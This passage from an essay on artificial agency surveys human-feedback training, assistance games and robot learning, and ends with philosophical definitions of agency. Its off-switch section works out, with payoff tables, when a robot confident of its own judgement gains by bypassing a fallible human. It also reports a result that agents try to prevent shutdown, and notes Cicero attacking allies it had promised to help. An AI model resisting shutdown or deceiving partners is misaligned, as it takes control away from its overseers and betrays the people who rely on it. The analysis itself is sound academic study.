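However, the system pursues a prediction of people's judgements, and that prediction can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated answers based on the true score. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies became very long. The reward network had captured half of the aim, much as the CoinRun player had learned a substitute for the coin. The researchers concluded that people need to keep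 giving feedback as the system learns, because its new skills take it into situations that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

### Following requests in the Playhouse

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team combined copying and feedback in three studies of simulated players that take requests from people. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), two people controlled robots in the Playroom, a virtual environment full of toys and furniture. One, the setter, typed a request or question, such as "please lift the object next to the magenta table", and the other, the solver, carried it out or answered it. The team recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of play, and trained a network to take the solver's place.

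Human judges rated a network trained only by copying people as successful in 20% of episodes, and people as successful in more than 90%. Extra training in matching words to scenes raised the network's rate to 37%. The researchers then trained another network to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the system, and rewarded the system when this network classified its behaviour as human. This gave the system practice at getting back to situations like those people reach, which plain copying does not provide. The best version succeeded 57% of the time, and 59% in live sessions with people.

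The versions with this practice predicted a person's exact movements less accurately than the plain copies did, but were much better at doing what the setter had asked. Someone who asks for a ball to be put on the bed cares where the ball ends up, not which way the solver walks round the table. A system can therefore serve the setter better by departing from what the human solver did.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced a new multi-room environment, the Playhouse, with longer episodes. With a better network, the system reached a success rate of over 70% in live sessions, about three quarters of the human rate. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people watched recordings and made 5.1 million marks at moments when the system got closer to or further from what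 the setter wanted. The team turned these marks into a reward with nearly the same formula as Christiano and colleagues, but compared two moments in one episode instead of two clips, because episodes with different rooms and requests are hard to compare.

The resulting network estimates how well things are going, $U(x_t)$, from everything seen and said up to time $t$. The reward at each step is the change in this estimate:

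$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

The system gets a reward for picking up the right toy and a penalty for dropping it. If the reward and penalty are equal, it gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the toy. Reinforcement learning on this reward, together with more imitation, raised the live success rate to 89%, which was 93% of people's rate in the same role. After two rounds of feedback on building towers, the system outscored people at that task.

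A version that trained on rewards from six hand-written tests did well on those tests and badly with people. This suggests that the variety of human requests matters as much as the reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that people give somewhat easier instructions to a less able partner, so the live scores probably overstate how well the weaker systems perform. The method also relies on people to recognise progress. If a long task requires a step that usually counts as a mistake, such as emptying a shelf before tidying it, the system may avoid that step.

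### When the system has to infer the goal

In all of these methods, people's judgements or actions are data for training, and by the time the system is in use it treats its goal as settled. An *assistance game* makes the person's goal something the system is still finding out as it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward

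$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions. The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the human wants, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

Suppose the kitchen robot assigns equal probability to its owner making a cake and making pancakes. Suppose also that 80% of people who make cakes take out a cake tin early on, but only 10% of people who make pancakes do. When the owner takes out a tin, the probability of a cake rises to $0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89\%$, so turning on the oven is now likely to help.

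Since the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although nobody programmed either of them to do so. The human may take out the tin earlier than necessary just to let the robot know. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the human's best action therefore depends on both the goal and what the robot currently believes. This makes assistance games hard to solve, because each player has to reason about how the other will interpret an action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for a simplified version that repeats many times, in which the human and the assistant each learn their own part.

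Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used small grids and at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved to Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant searches ahead in the style of AlphaZero, using a network that also predicts what the person will do next and what they want. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without search, and people who built with it needed significantly fewer actions of their own.

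Like a tool, this assistant gets its goal from a person. But a tool's user has to decide on each use, while the person building in Minecraft only has to start. The assistant then decides where the next block should go, and stops or changes course when the person removes one. It is more of an agent than a copy of a human helper would be, because it responds more closely to what its user wants.

### A reason to allow the off-switch

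A robot that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

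$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, so it needs no separate rule about obedience. This advantage depends on the assumptions that the person is fairly rational and that the robot is uncertain about what the person wants. The table shows how the calculation changes when either assumption weakens.

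| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who is never wrong | Defer to someone who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot does better by deferring only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 95% sure has a reason to bypass anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the person might stop a good action by mistake. A person who approves every request without reading it adds nothing either, because waiting for that person is worth 2, the same as acting at once.

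So the argument is weakest for a system that has learned a great deal about people, or believes it has. A robot that is wrongly certain will still ignore the switch. Designers could keep the robot very uncertain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that it would then defer too often to be much use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a related result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the button being pressed. The robot in the off-switch game is an exception only while it thinks the person's decision can tell it something about the goal.

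Many robots would also have more than one person to please. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that people who want different things may have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, a person who likes the house slightly warm, but whose family likes it cool, might pretend to want it hot to pull the average up. Fickinger and colleagues study whether it helps if people have to show their preferences through choices that involve some sacrifice. Someone who had to sit in a hot room to show a preference for heat might exaggerate less.

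The robot in this game comes close to being an agent in the legal sense, even though it accepts being switched off. It could carry on, but it waits because waiting serves the person's goal better. This makes it different from a tool such as a surgeon's instrument, which stops when the surgeon stops because it can't do anything else.

### Playing with strangers

A skilful system that has practised only with copies of itself can still be a poor partner for people. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver as many soups as possible. Programs trained by self-play scored very well with their own copies but much worse with people. Programs that practised with a model of a human player, which the researchers had made by imitation learning, generally worked better with real people.

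Self-play had worked so well for AlphaZero because chess is a contest, and a strategy that holds up against the strongest opponent is also safe against a weaker one. In a shared kitchen, two copies of a program may settle on a habit such as always walking clockwise. The habit works until a person comes round the other way, and a program that relies on it may then just stand there. The imitation model cooked badly, but practising with it taught the other program to expect human behaviour. Copying people was useful here because it produced a world model that included a person.

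Human partners adapt too. *The Convention Gap* (2026) studied people playing a cooperative card game with several AI partners. Players can't see their own cards and rely on hints, which often imply more than they state when they are good. The study compared people's success in playing cards with the success predicted from the literal content of the hints. The gap between the two depended on the AI partner, even when the same people played with more than one. People chose which cards to risk with each partner, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that how well people infer the unstated meaning of hints depends partly on which partner gives them.

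Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It had to cooperate with its human rivals because players need allies to do well, though any ally may break a promise. Cicero predicted the other players' moves from their positions and messages, planned its own moves, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Its developers kept its planning close to how people play, because pure self-play leads to conventions that human allies don't share. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

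Like the Minecraft assistant, Cicero worked out what people wanted and helped them get it, at least for a few turns. But the assistant helped because the builder's goal was its only goal, while Cicero helped in order to win. Its developers trained it to send messages that matched its intentions at the time, but it could change its plans afterwards, and critics have pointed to cases where it attacked allies it had promised to support. Learning about people made both systems more capable agents because it gave them more to reason with. Only the assistant was also something like its partner's tool, because its reasoning served its partner's goal.

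Even an assistant with no goals of its own can take too much away from the person it helps. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) examines AI companions in virtual reality games, with modes that range from leaving the player to solve a puzzle alone to solving it all for them. Such help may reduce the player's effort but also change their sense of being the one who acts. A companion that treats solving the puzzle as the goal will do everything itself. If it recognised that the player wanted to solve the puzzle, it would often do best to wait, and an observer would then struggle to distinguish it from an unused tool.

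## When is a robot an agent rather than a machine?

A robot arm that welds car doors is powerful and works unattended for weeks, yet few people would call it an agent. A technician stores a sequence of positions in its controller, and the arm repeats them. Sensors in the joints correct small errors as it moves, but the arm cannot detect whether a door is there. If the conveyor stops bringing doors, the arm keeps repeating the same motions. *Open Questions in Robot Learning* (Zhu, 2020) distinguishes custom-built robots of this kind, which human experts program with special-purpose behaviours, from general-purpose robots for places where the tasks keep changing.

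Engineers can narrow the gap a little at a time. A switch that halts the arm when no door is present makes it about as responsive as a thermostat. A camera lets it find a door that is a few centimetres out of place and shift the whole stored path to match. Even then, somebody has decided in advance how the arm should respond to each thing its sensors can detect. If a door fell on the floor, an agent would pick it up because it couldn't weld the door otherwise. Since the 1960s, roboticists have built machines that take intermediate steps like this, though for a long time they disagreed about how to do it.

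### A plan or a set of reflexes

The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, between 1966 and 1972. Shakey worked in a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. Its program kept a list of logical statements about the rooms around it, such as where each block was. It also stored what must be true before each action and what would be true afterwards. Given a goal, a planner searched for a series of actions that would achieve it. When someone told Shakey to push a block off a platform, it pushed a ramp up to the platform, rolled up the ramp and pushed the block.

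Moving the ramp was useful only because of what it made possible later, so Shakey was clearly doing one thing for the sake of another. In this design, the planner makes the robot an agent, and the body just carries out the plan. But a plan is only as reliable as the robot's model of its surroundings. Shakey's builders gave it bare rooms with simple blocks, and it still worked slowly. They also had to add a program to check whether a plan still applied while Shakey was carrying it out.

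Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected this design in the 1980s. He built robots from layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the robot had no central model or plan.

One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices, much like the robot in Sutton and Barto's example. Its arm started moving when the wheels stopped turning, without any message that a can was within reach, and its hand closed whenever something interrupted a light beam between the fingers. A person could therefore put a can straight into the hand and Herbert would take it and carry on, whereas Shakey's planner would have had to make a new plan.

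Brooks held that an observer who sees a purpose in such a robot is describing a pattern in its behaviour, and that nothing inside the robot represents that purpose. His view is close to Dennett's, and it locates agency in the interaction between a body and its surroundings, without a planner directing the body. The drawback is that making Herbert fetch cups instead of cans would have required redesigning some of its layers, while Shakey could accept a new goal in a sentence. Shakey could also save a successful plan in a general form and reuse it, but otherwise neither robot learned. Under Butlin's test, both robots would hardly count as agents.

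### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Like Shakey, it accepts a new goal in a sentence, but it needs no list of logical statements about the room. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, describe one such model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It controls two arms in a cycle:

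1. The model receives images from three cameras (one between the arms and one on each wrist), the positions of the joints, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. A language model that can also process images, with 4 billion adjustable numbers, writes down the next sub-task, for example "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces a short run of joint angles and gripper commands, at a rate of 50 per second.
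4. The arms move, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. The sub-task changes less often than the movements do.

So the design shares features with both older robots. The written sub-task is a one-step plan, and the level below it turns images into movement without any map that a person could read.

The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. During training, a program blends a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

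$$a^{\eta} = \eta\, a + (1-\eta)\,\omega$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$. Take a single joint. If the demonstrated angle is 30°, the noise happens to be 10° and $\eta$ is 0.25, the network receives 15° and should answer −20°. In use there is no demonstrated angle, so the network starts from pure noise, estimates the difference, removes a little of it, and repeats this until a usable movement is left.

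Choosing an angle by flow matching helps when demonstrators did the same task in different ways. If half of them reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that had to give one best answer might average the two and knock the cup over. With flow matching, the network takes one route or the other, depending on the noise it starts from.

Developers usually train these models first on demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely. The resulting models are fragile, because one small error leads to situations that no demonstration covers. They are also slow, because the training doesn't reward them for being faster than the person they copy. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), models trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average over five household and workshop tasks, while people operating the same robots remotely succeeded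 about 81% of the time.

### Attempts that come with a score

Physical Intelligence's remedy is to let the robot practise. It added one input to its earlier model, $\pi_{0.6}$, and called the result $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. The extra input is a short text stating whether an action was better or worse than a chosen standard. Amin and colleagues train the model in these steps:

1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then from demonstrations of one task, such as folding shirts.
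2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. Afterwards, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how well things are going at each moment.
4. A program uses these predictions to label every action as positive or negative. It always labels the expert's corrections positive.
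5. The model trains again on everything, good and bad, with the labels included. When the robot goes back to work, the label is always set to "positive".

Every time step costs the robot 1 point, success ends the attempt at no further cost, and failure brings a large penalty. When an attempt is going to succeed, then, the value $V$ is minus the number of steps left. The label depends on the *advantage* of an action, which compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

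$$A = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $o$ is what the robot observes. Suppose a half-folded shirt looks 100 steps from finished. Ten steps later it looks 80 steps from finished, so the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, and the robot has gained time. If it had dropped a sleeve and now looked 105 steps from finished, the advantage would be $-10 - 105 + 100 = -15$. Actions above a threshold, which differs from task to task, get the positive label.

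The last step of this training is supervised learning, but the labels depend on the results of the system's own actions, as in AlphaZero's training. By Butlin's test, a model that began by copying can therefore become an agent through this kind of practice.

Practice certainly makes the robot a better worker. Amin and colleagues found that it more than doubled throughput, the number of successes per hour, for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry, which they measured with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly took more data. Its throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice the original level after the second. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt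 with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led the earlier model to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

One of these robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break, but it learned nothing during the shift. The researchers collect a batch of attempts, retrain, and load the new version, and its policy doesn't change while the robot works. They start each retraining from the original general model so that errors don't build up from round to round. People still mark the attempts, correct some of them and put things back in place.

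### Ninety-six robots with one policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no corrections after an initial period of human teaching. Its two-armed robots share one policy and one store of successful attempts. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of that robot's observations from just before the end of the attempt. It then searches the store for the ten or so moments in successful attempts when the scene and the position of the arms were most similar. The policy trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. For example, after one robot fumbles a charger, the shared policy may train more on a movement that worked for another robot.

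The researchers tested the results on two robots that had taken no part in the training, with 120 trials for each task.

| Task | Robots that practised | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

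Only the last task used all 96 robots. Packing reached 86.7% with 16 robots. With eight, the policy ended up worse than it began, perhaps because they didn't produce a rich enough collection of successes. Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so a bigger fleet also produced more data. The results can't show whether 96 robots learn better than a few robots that practise for much longer.

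The study also compares its method with two others. The first, its own version of Physical Intelligence's method, ended at 75.0% on packing, lower than where it started. But that version ran for only one round, and Amin and colleagues had also seen throughput fall after the first round of box assembly. The second, RL Token, is a 2026 method from several of the researchers behind $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. It leaves the large model frozen and trains a small network on top of it as the robot works. RL Token learned on a single robot, so this comparison is also uneven.

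A robot that copies its own successes learns from consequences more crudely than one that scores each action. If it drops the charger, picks it up again and finishes the job, the whole attempt is stored for copying, including the drop. But whether an attempt is copied depends on its result, which the robot's own actions produced. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, which credits each action with everything that followed it, and copying successes seems similar enough to qualify for the same reason.

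It is harder to decide how many agents there are. Each robot senses its own table and moves its own arms, and different robots may be running different versions of the policy at any moment. But no robot learns by itself. A mistake at one table changes what happens at all the others, and the system that adapts includes the whole fleet, the training program and the people who mark the attempts. Someone standing next to a robot can sensibly treat it as a separate agent, but the fleet is the better unit for predicting what that robot will do next month.

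### A robot that picks its own exercises

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot more control over its practice. The system, FIND, uses one robot arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, and a mug with a stand to hang it on. Its eight tasks form four pairs, and the two tasks in each pair undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. Nobody resets the table between attempts, because the arrangement left by one task is the starting point for another.

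A language model that can process images looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible. FIND then picks one at random, with a weight for each task of

$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1 - \hat{p}_i)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps any task from disappearing. Suppose three tasks are possible, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so FIND picks them with probabilities of about 7%, 36% and 57%. After the attempt, the language model compares pictures from before and after and decides whether it worked. On 100 test pairs of pictures, its verdict agreed with people's every time.

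In FIND, the robot's main model stays frozen while a small network learns by reinforcement learning to add corrections to the robot's movements. FIND uses a correction only when another network predicts that it will help. People judged the results in separate trials, and the average success rate over five runs rose from 55% to 71.9%. The gain was much smaller when either the check on corrections or the preference for tasks the robot does poorly was removed. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to step in 30 times, mostly because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The robot therefore practised mostly on its own, but for no more than 48 minutes at a stretch.

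The title *Find Something You Can't Do* overstates what the system does, because people wrote the list of tasks. Fang and colleagues also assume that the robot can already do each task some of the time. Without that assumption, a task that was possible in the scene but beyond the robot's skill would keep the maximum weight for ever, much as a simple curious system keeps watching random static on a television. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* goes further with a coding agent that proposes its own tasks, which have to be new but learnable, and saves the programs that work. Both systems, like the SIMA Team's task setter, choose what to practise, but people decide what the practice is for.

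### A walker that has finished learning

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that learned to walk entirely in simulation. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, simulated thousands of them at once, each with slightly different physical properties. A single network learned to control all of them on varied ground and through trips, slips and shoves. It earned reward for moving at the required speed, saving power, staying upright and walking like a person. A few hours of computing produced years of simulated experience. Figure then ran the trained network on ten real robots without changing it.

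Like the frozen DQN, this network is an agent by Butlin's test but generally not by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The walker also has little to decide. It recovers skilfully from a shove but does not choose where it goes, since keeping to a required speed is part of its task. It is much like Brooks's lowest layer, which kept a robot from hitting things while other layers directed where it went. Most people would describe their own balance in a similar way, as a part of them rather than a second agent inside them.

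### When another AI writes the program

In November 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, announced a system in which AI agents program the robot. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, Graph-as-Policy. The agents build a program from ready-made blocks for perception, planning and control, such as a block that finds an object or one that plans a grasp. They run the program in simulation on many versions of the task at once, then change the blocks, connections or settings to make it faster and more reliable. The system is for narrow jobs that still vary too much for a welding arm. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the examples of parcels that arrive in different positions and cables that bend differently every time.

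This works better than earlier results suggested. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study with several of the same researchers, tested how well AI models control robots by writing programs. In March, none of the twelve models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. Graph-as-Policy gives its agents many attempts. According to a summary of *GaP*, it succeeds 93–99% of the time when objects change position, while vision-language-action models drop to about 20%. On a two-armed crate-washing task, it matched code that engineers had written by hand.

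*AI Agents Let Robots Quickly Master New Skills* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes one of Berkeley's tests, in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot doing the job and access to a simulator. In less than an hour, the model built a simulation of the scene, including how the sponge squashes. It then wrote and refined a program that worked on the real robot. In one trial, the robot knocked the rod over because the program relied on a wrong estimate of its weight. The researchers gave the model a video of the failure, and it corrected both the simulation and the program.

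The agent here seems to be the robot and its AI programmer together, because only the pair could try the job, fail and then do it differently. The finished program can run without the AI that wrote it. It locates objects and plans grasps, so it can cope with a rod that has moved, and in that respect it resembles Shakey. But without the AI to correct it, the program would have kept knocking over the heavy rod. The AI, for its part, had no way to touch the rod.

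This resembles Kenton and colleagues' thermostat and its maker, except that their maker was a human engineer. At Berkeley, software does most of the engineer's work, so the pair might reasonably count as an artificial agent. People still chose the task, filmed the failure and decided to hand it over. As software takes on more of this work, examining the robot alone will be less helpful. Zhang reports that Ambi Robotics has already used the method to analyse data from its parcel-sorting robots and update their behaviour. Tests showed a gain of more than 15,000 parcels per robot per year, or about 41 a day, and about 30% of the company's US fleet now has the update.

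### Does the body have to be real?

Brooks thought it mattered whether a robot was real or simulated, because a researcher who builds a simulation has to decide what to put in it and may leave out the things that make the real problem hard. The metal rod's weight, for example, was wrong in the simulation, and only the real rod could reveal the error. Figure admits that a policy trained in simulation is sure to work only on simulated robots, which is why it varied their properties so much. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that learned world models contain errors, which a policy may exploit in ways that make its results look better than they are, so these models can't replace physical measurements.

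These are good reasons to test robots in the real world, but weaker reasons to think that a simulated body can't belong to an agent. The mistake about the rod came to light because the rod's weight didn't depend on anyone's assumptions. A commercial video game can surprise an AI player in the same way if the player's developers didn't help make the game. The agents that fought the Ender Dragon, for example, kept dying in a world that didn't depend on their beliefs about it.

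An AI system does not seem to need a physical body to be an agent. The network that controls Figure's walking robot controlled simulated legs first, with the same weights. If it is an agent in the robot, it is hard to see what it lacked in the simulation. Having a body is also not enough, since a humanoid that someone steers through a headset is still a tool. Nor does a policy have to belong to one body. Google DeepMind hopes to run many different robots with one model, as Rogers (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*.

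Mistakes are harder to undo with a real body than in a simulation. A simulation can restart instantly, whereas FIND needed a person to retrieve a mug from a bad spot. This is a difference of degree, because a programmer could write a simulation that never restarts, and a laboratory robot's attendant undoes most of its mistakes.

Real robots also break down. Among the 96 robots, something failed every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. Software restarted the failed programs and people repaired the hardware, with no help from the policy. So although these robots have bodies, they do very little to keep themselves going, which some people may require of an agent. Having a real body mostly affects what a system can learn and how much damage it can do.

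### Practice in simulation or on the job

Roboticists disagree about where future robots will learn. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robot models will develop as language models did. Language models first learned by imitating huge amounts of text, which left them prone to confident mistakes and errors about cause and effect. Reinforcement learning then scored them on the results of whole attempts at problems, and Vedder credits this with removing most of those faults. Robot models are still at the imitation stage and unreliable, and people can't correct them by hand for every new task. Vedder is therefore highly confident that the winning method will be large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in traditional physics simulators, which developers would base on real scenes.

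Figure's walking robot and Berkeley's sponge both support this. Building an accurate simulation used to take a lot of skilled work, but an AI model has now built one from a video in less than an hour. If that works for most tasks, a robot could practice in simulation millions of times for very little money.

However, the comparison with language models is imperfect, because a program that checks a mathematical answer during training applies the same standard that will apply in use, while a simulated shirt is only roughly like a real one. There are also more options than Vedder's argument suggests. The robots in the fleet study got better at handling real cables, boxes and cloth without anyone correcting their movements after the initial teaching, and $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ needed only hundreds of attempts per round rather than millions. People still had to reset the scenes and mark the results,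 but FIND has begun to automate both. Jin (2026), in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, disagrees with Vedder and argues that robots should improve by accumulating experience.

The two approaches will probably mix, as they did when a real accident with the rod improved a simulation, but the balance between them will affect how much a household robot changes once someone owns it. If Vedder is right, the robot could arrive with its learning finished and adapt only as far as its memory of recent events allows. If learning from fleets becomes the main approach, the robot will keep changing after its owner has got used to it, partly because of what happened in other people's homes.

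## Is being an agent a matter of fact, of degree or of viewpoint?

A household robot may learn for years and still do almost nothing to keep itself in existence, because people repair it and decide when to replace it. Some philosophers hold that agents are a real kind of thing in nature, and that this dependence on people rules out today's robots. Others think that agency comes in degrees, so asking whether a robot is an agent is a bit like asking whether a person is tall. Still others argue that the answer depends partly on how the person asking chooses to describe the robot.

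### Agents that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line. It has to be the source of what it does. It also has to act according to norms of its own, so that its actions can succeed or fail for the agent itself. They try the conditions on five cases:

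| Case | Sets its own boundary? | Source of the activity? | Serves its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

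Being the source of an action is hard to define. A gliding bird is clearly acting, even though the wind does nearly all the work. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in almost the same way as someone who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that a system sometimes changes how it interacts with its surroundings, as the diver does by jumping.

They defend the boundary condition with a regress argument. If a robot is a single thing only because an observer treats it as one, we still need to know what makes the observer a single thing. If that takes another observer, the explanation never ends. So some things must mark themselves off from their surroundings. A living cell does this because its chemical reactions build the membrane that contains them. This is a good argument that such things exist, but it doesn't show that nothing else can be an agent.

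The full definition describes an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off. The agent adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. Under this definition, no designer has to supply the agent's norms, because whatever threatens the network is bad for it. A chess engine doesn't meet the definition because it continues to exist in the same way whether it wins or loses.

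A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock comes closer to being an agent. Driving needs charge, and driving to the dock restores it, so each process supports the other. But the robot turns back because a programmer wrote a rule such as "go home at 15%". Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a part which enforces a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, is in effect outside the system. A flat battery also does no harm to the robot, which sits on the carpet until somebody carries it to the dock, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food eventually falls apart.

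This definition excludes today's robots but leaves room for future ones. Being alive is enough for agency, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't think it is necessary, because the processes in the network could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Gardner and Baulin (2025) similarly describe fully autonomous, self-producing systems as "currently only biological". Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI has genuine agency, but their reasons are that it works within objectives that people programmed and cannot reflect critically on itself. They too leave open whether future AI could have agency.

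Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* allows social habits to count, and on that basis argues that groups, and people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Oddly, a driverless taxi might then not qualify while the company that runs it does, because the company's fares pay for the repairs, staff and electricity it needs to keep earning them.

The definition does explain whose goal a system is pursuing, which other accounts struggle to do. Food matters to the bacterium itself, whereas clean clothes matter only to a washing machine's owner. But the definition is much less help to someone stepping onto a crossing, who needs to know whether the approaching taxi will look for a way round them, because that doesn't depend on whether the taxi maintains itself.

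### Agents that represent what they might do

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, also treats agency as a matter of fact but bases it on a different property. A functional kind groups things by what they do, whatever they are made of, as "clock" covers both sundials and quartz watches. Davoody Beni defines an agent as something that can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, which means it can represent what would happen if it acted in various ways. The definition deliberately includes both natural and artificial agents.

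If an agent must represent what its possible actions would lead to, AlphaZero seems to qualify easily. Before it castles, it has searched through the opponent's possible replies to a queen sacrifice it will never play. Shakey, the robot that planned how to push a block off a platform, seems to qualify too. A plain Q-learner probably doesn't, since it stores a value for each action without representing the action's results.

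The bacterium is a doubtful case. It finds food by detecting whether a chemical's concentration is rising or falling and changing how its flagella turn. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it cannot even tell that it is moving through space. It does not model the places it might have swum to instead, unless "model" is used very loosely. The two accounts therefore disagree about each other's best examples, even though both treat agency as a real property.

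Despite this disagreement, there could still be a fact about what counts as an agent. For centuries, people used the word "jade" for two different minerals. "Agent" may also name two real kinds of thing: living things that maintain themselves, and systems that weigh up possible actions. People belong to both kinds, which may be why nobody had to separate them before there were chess programs. If so, AlphaZero is an agent in the second sense, because it weighs up possible moves, but not in the first, because it isn't alive and doesn't maintain itself.

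Even then, a system can model the outcomes of its actions more or less well. One program might look one move ahead and another ten, or a robot might predict where a cup will land but not whether it will break. Any cutoff for how good the model must be would be somewhat arbitrary, which is one reason to measure degrees of agency instead of deciding whether a system is an agent.

### Profiles in place of a verdict

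Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by its position on five separate dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Has at least a little | Has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and restoring them after disturbances | Bacterium | Pocket calculator |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on what it has learned | Program that learns to play a video game | Television |
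| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Robot that reaches its goals unaided | Language model that only produces text |
| Planning | Having learned that one step is useful for a later one | Reinforcement learner | System whose useful steps are all built in |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can examine and revise | Person | Bacterium |

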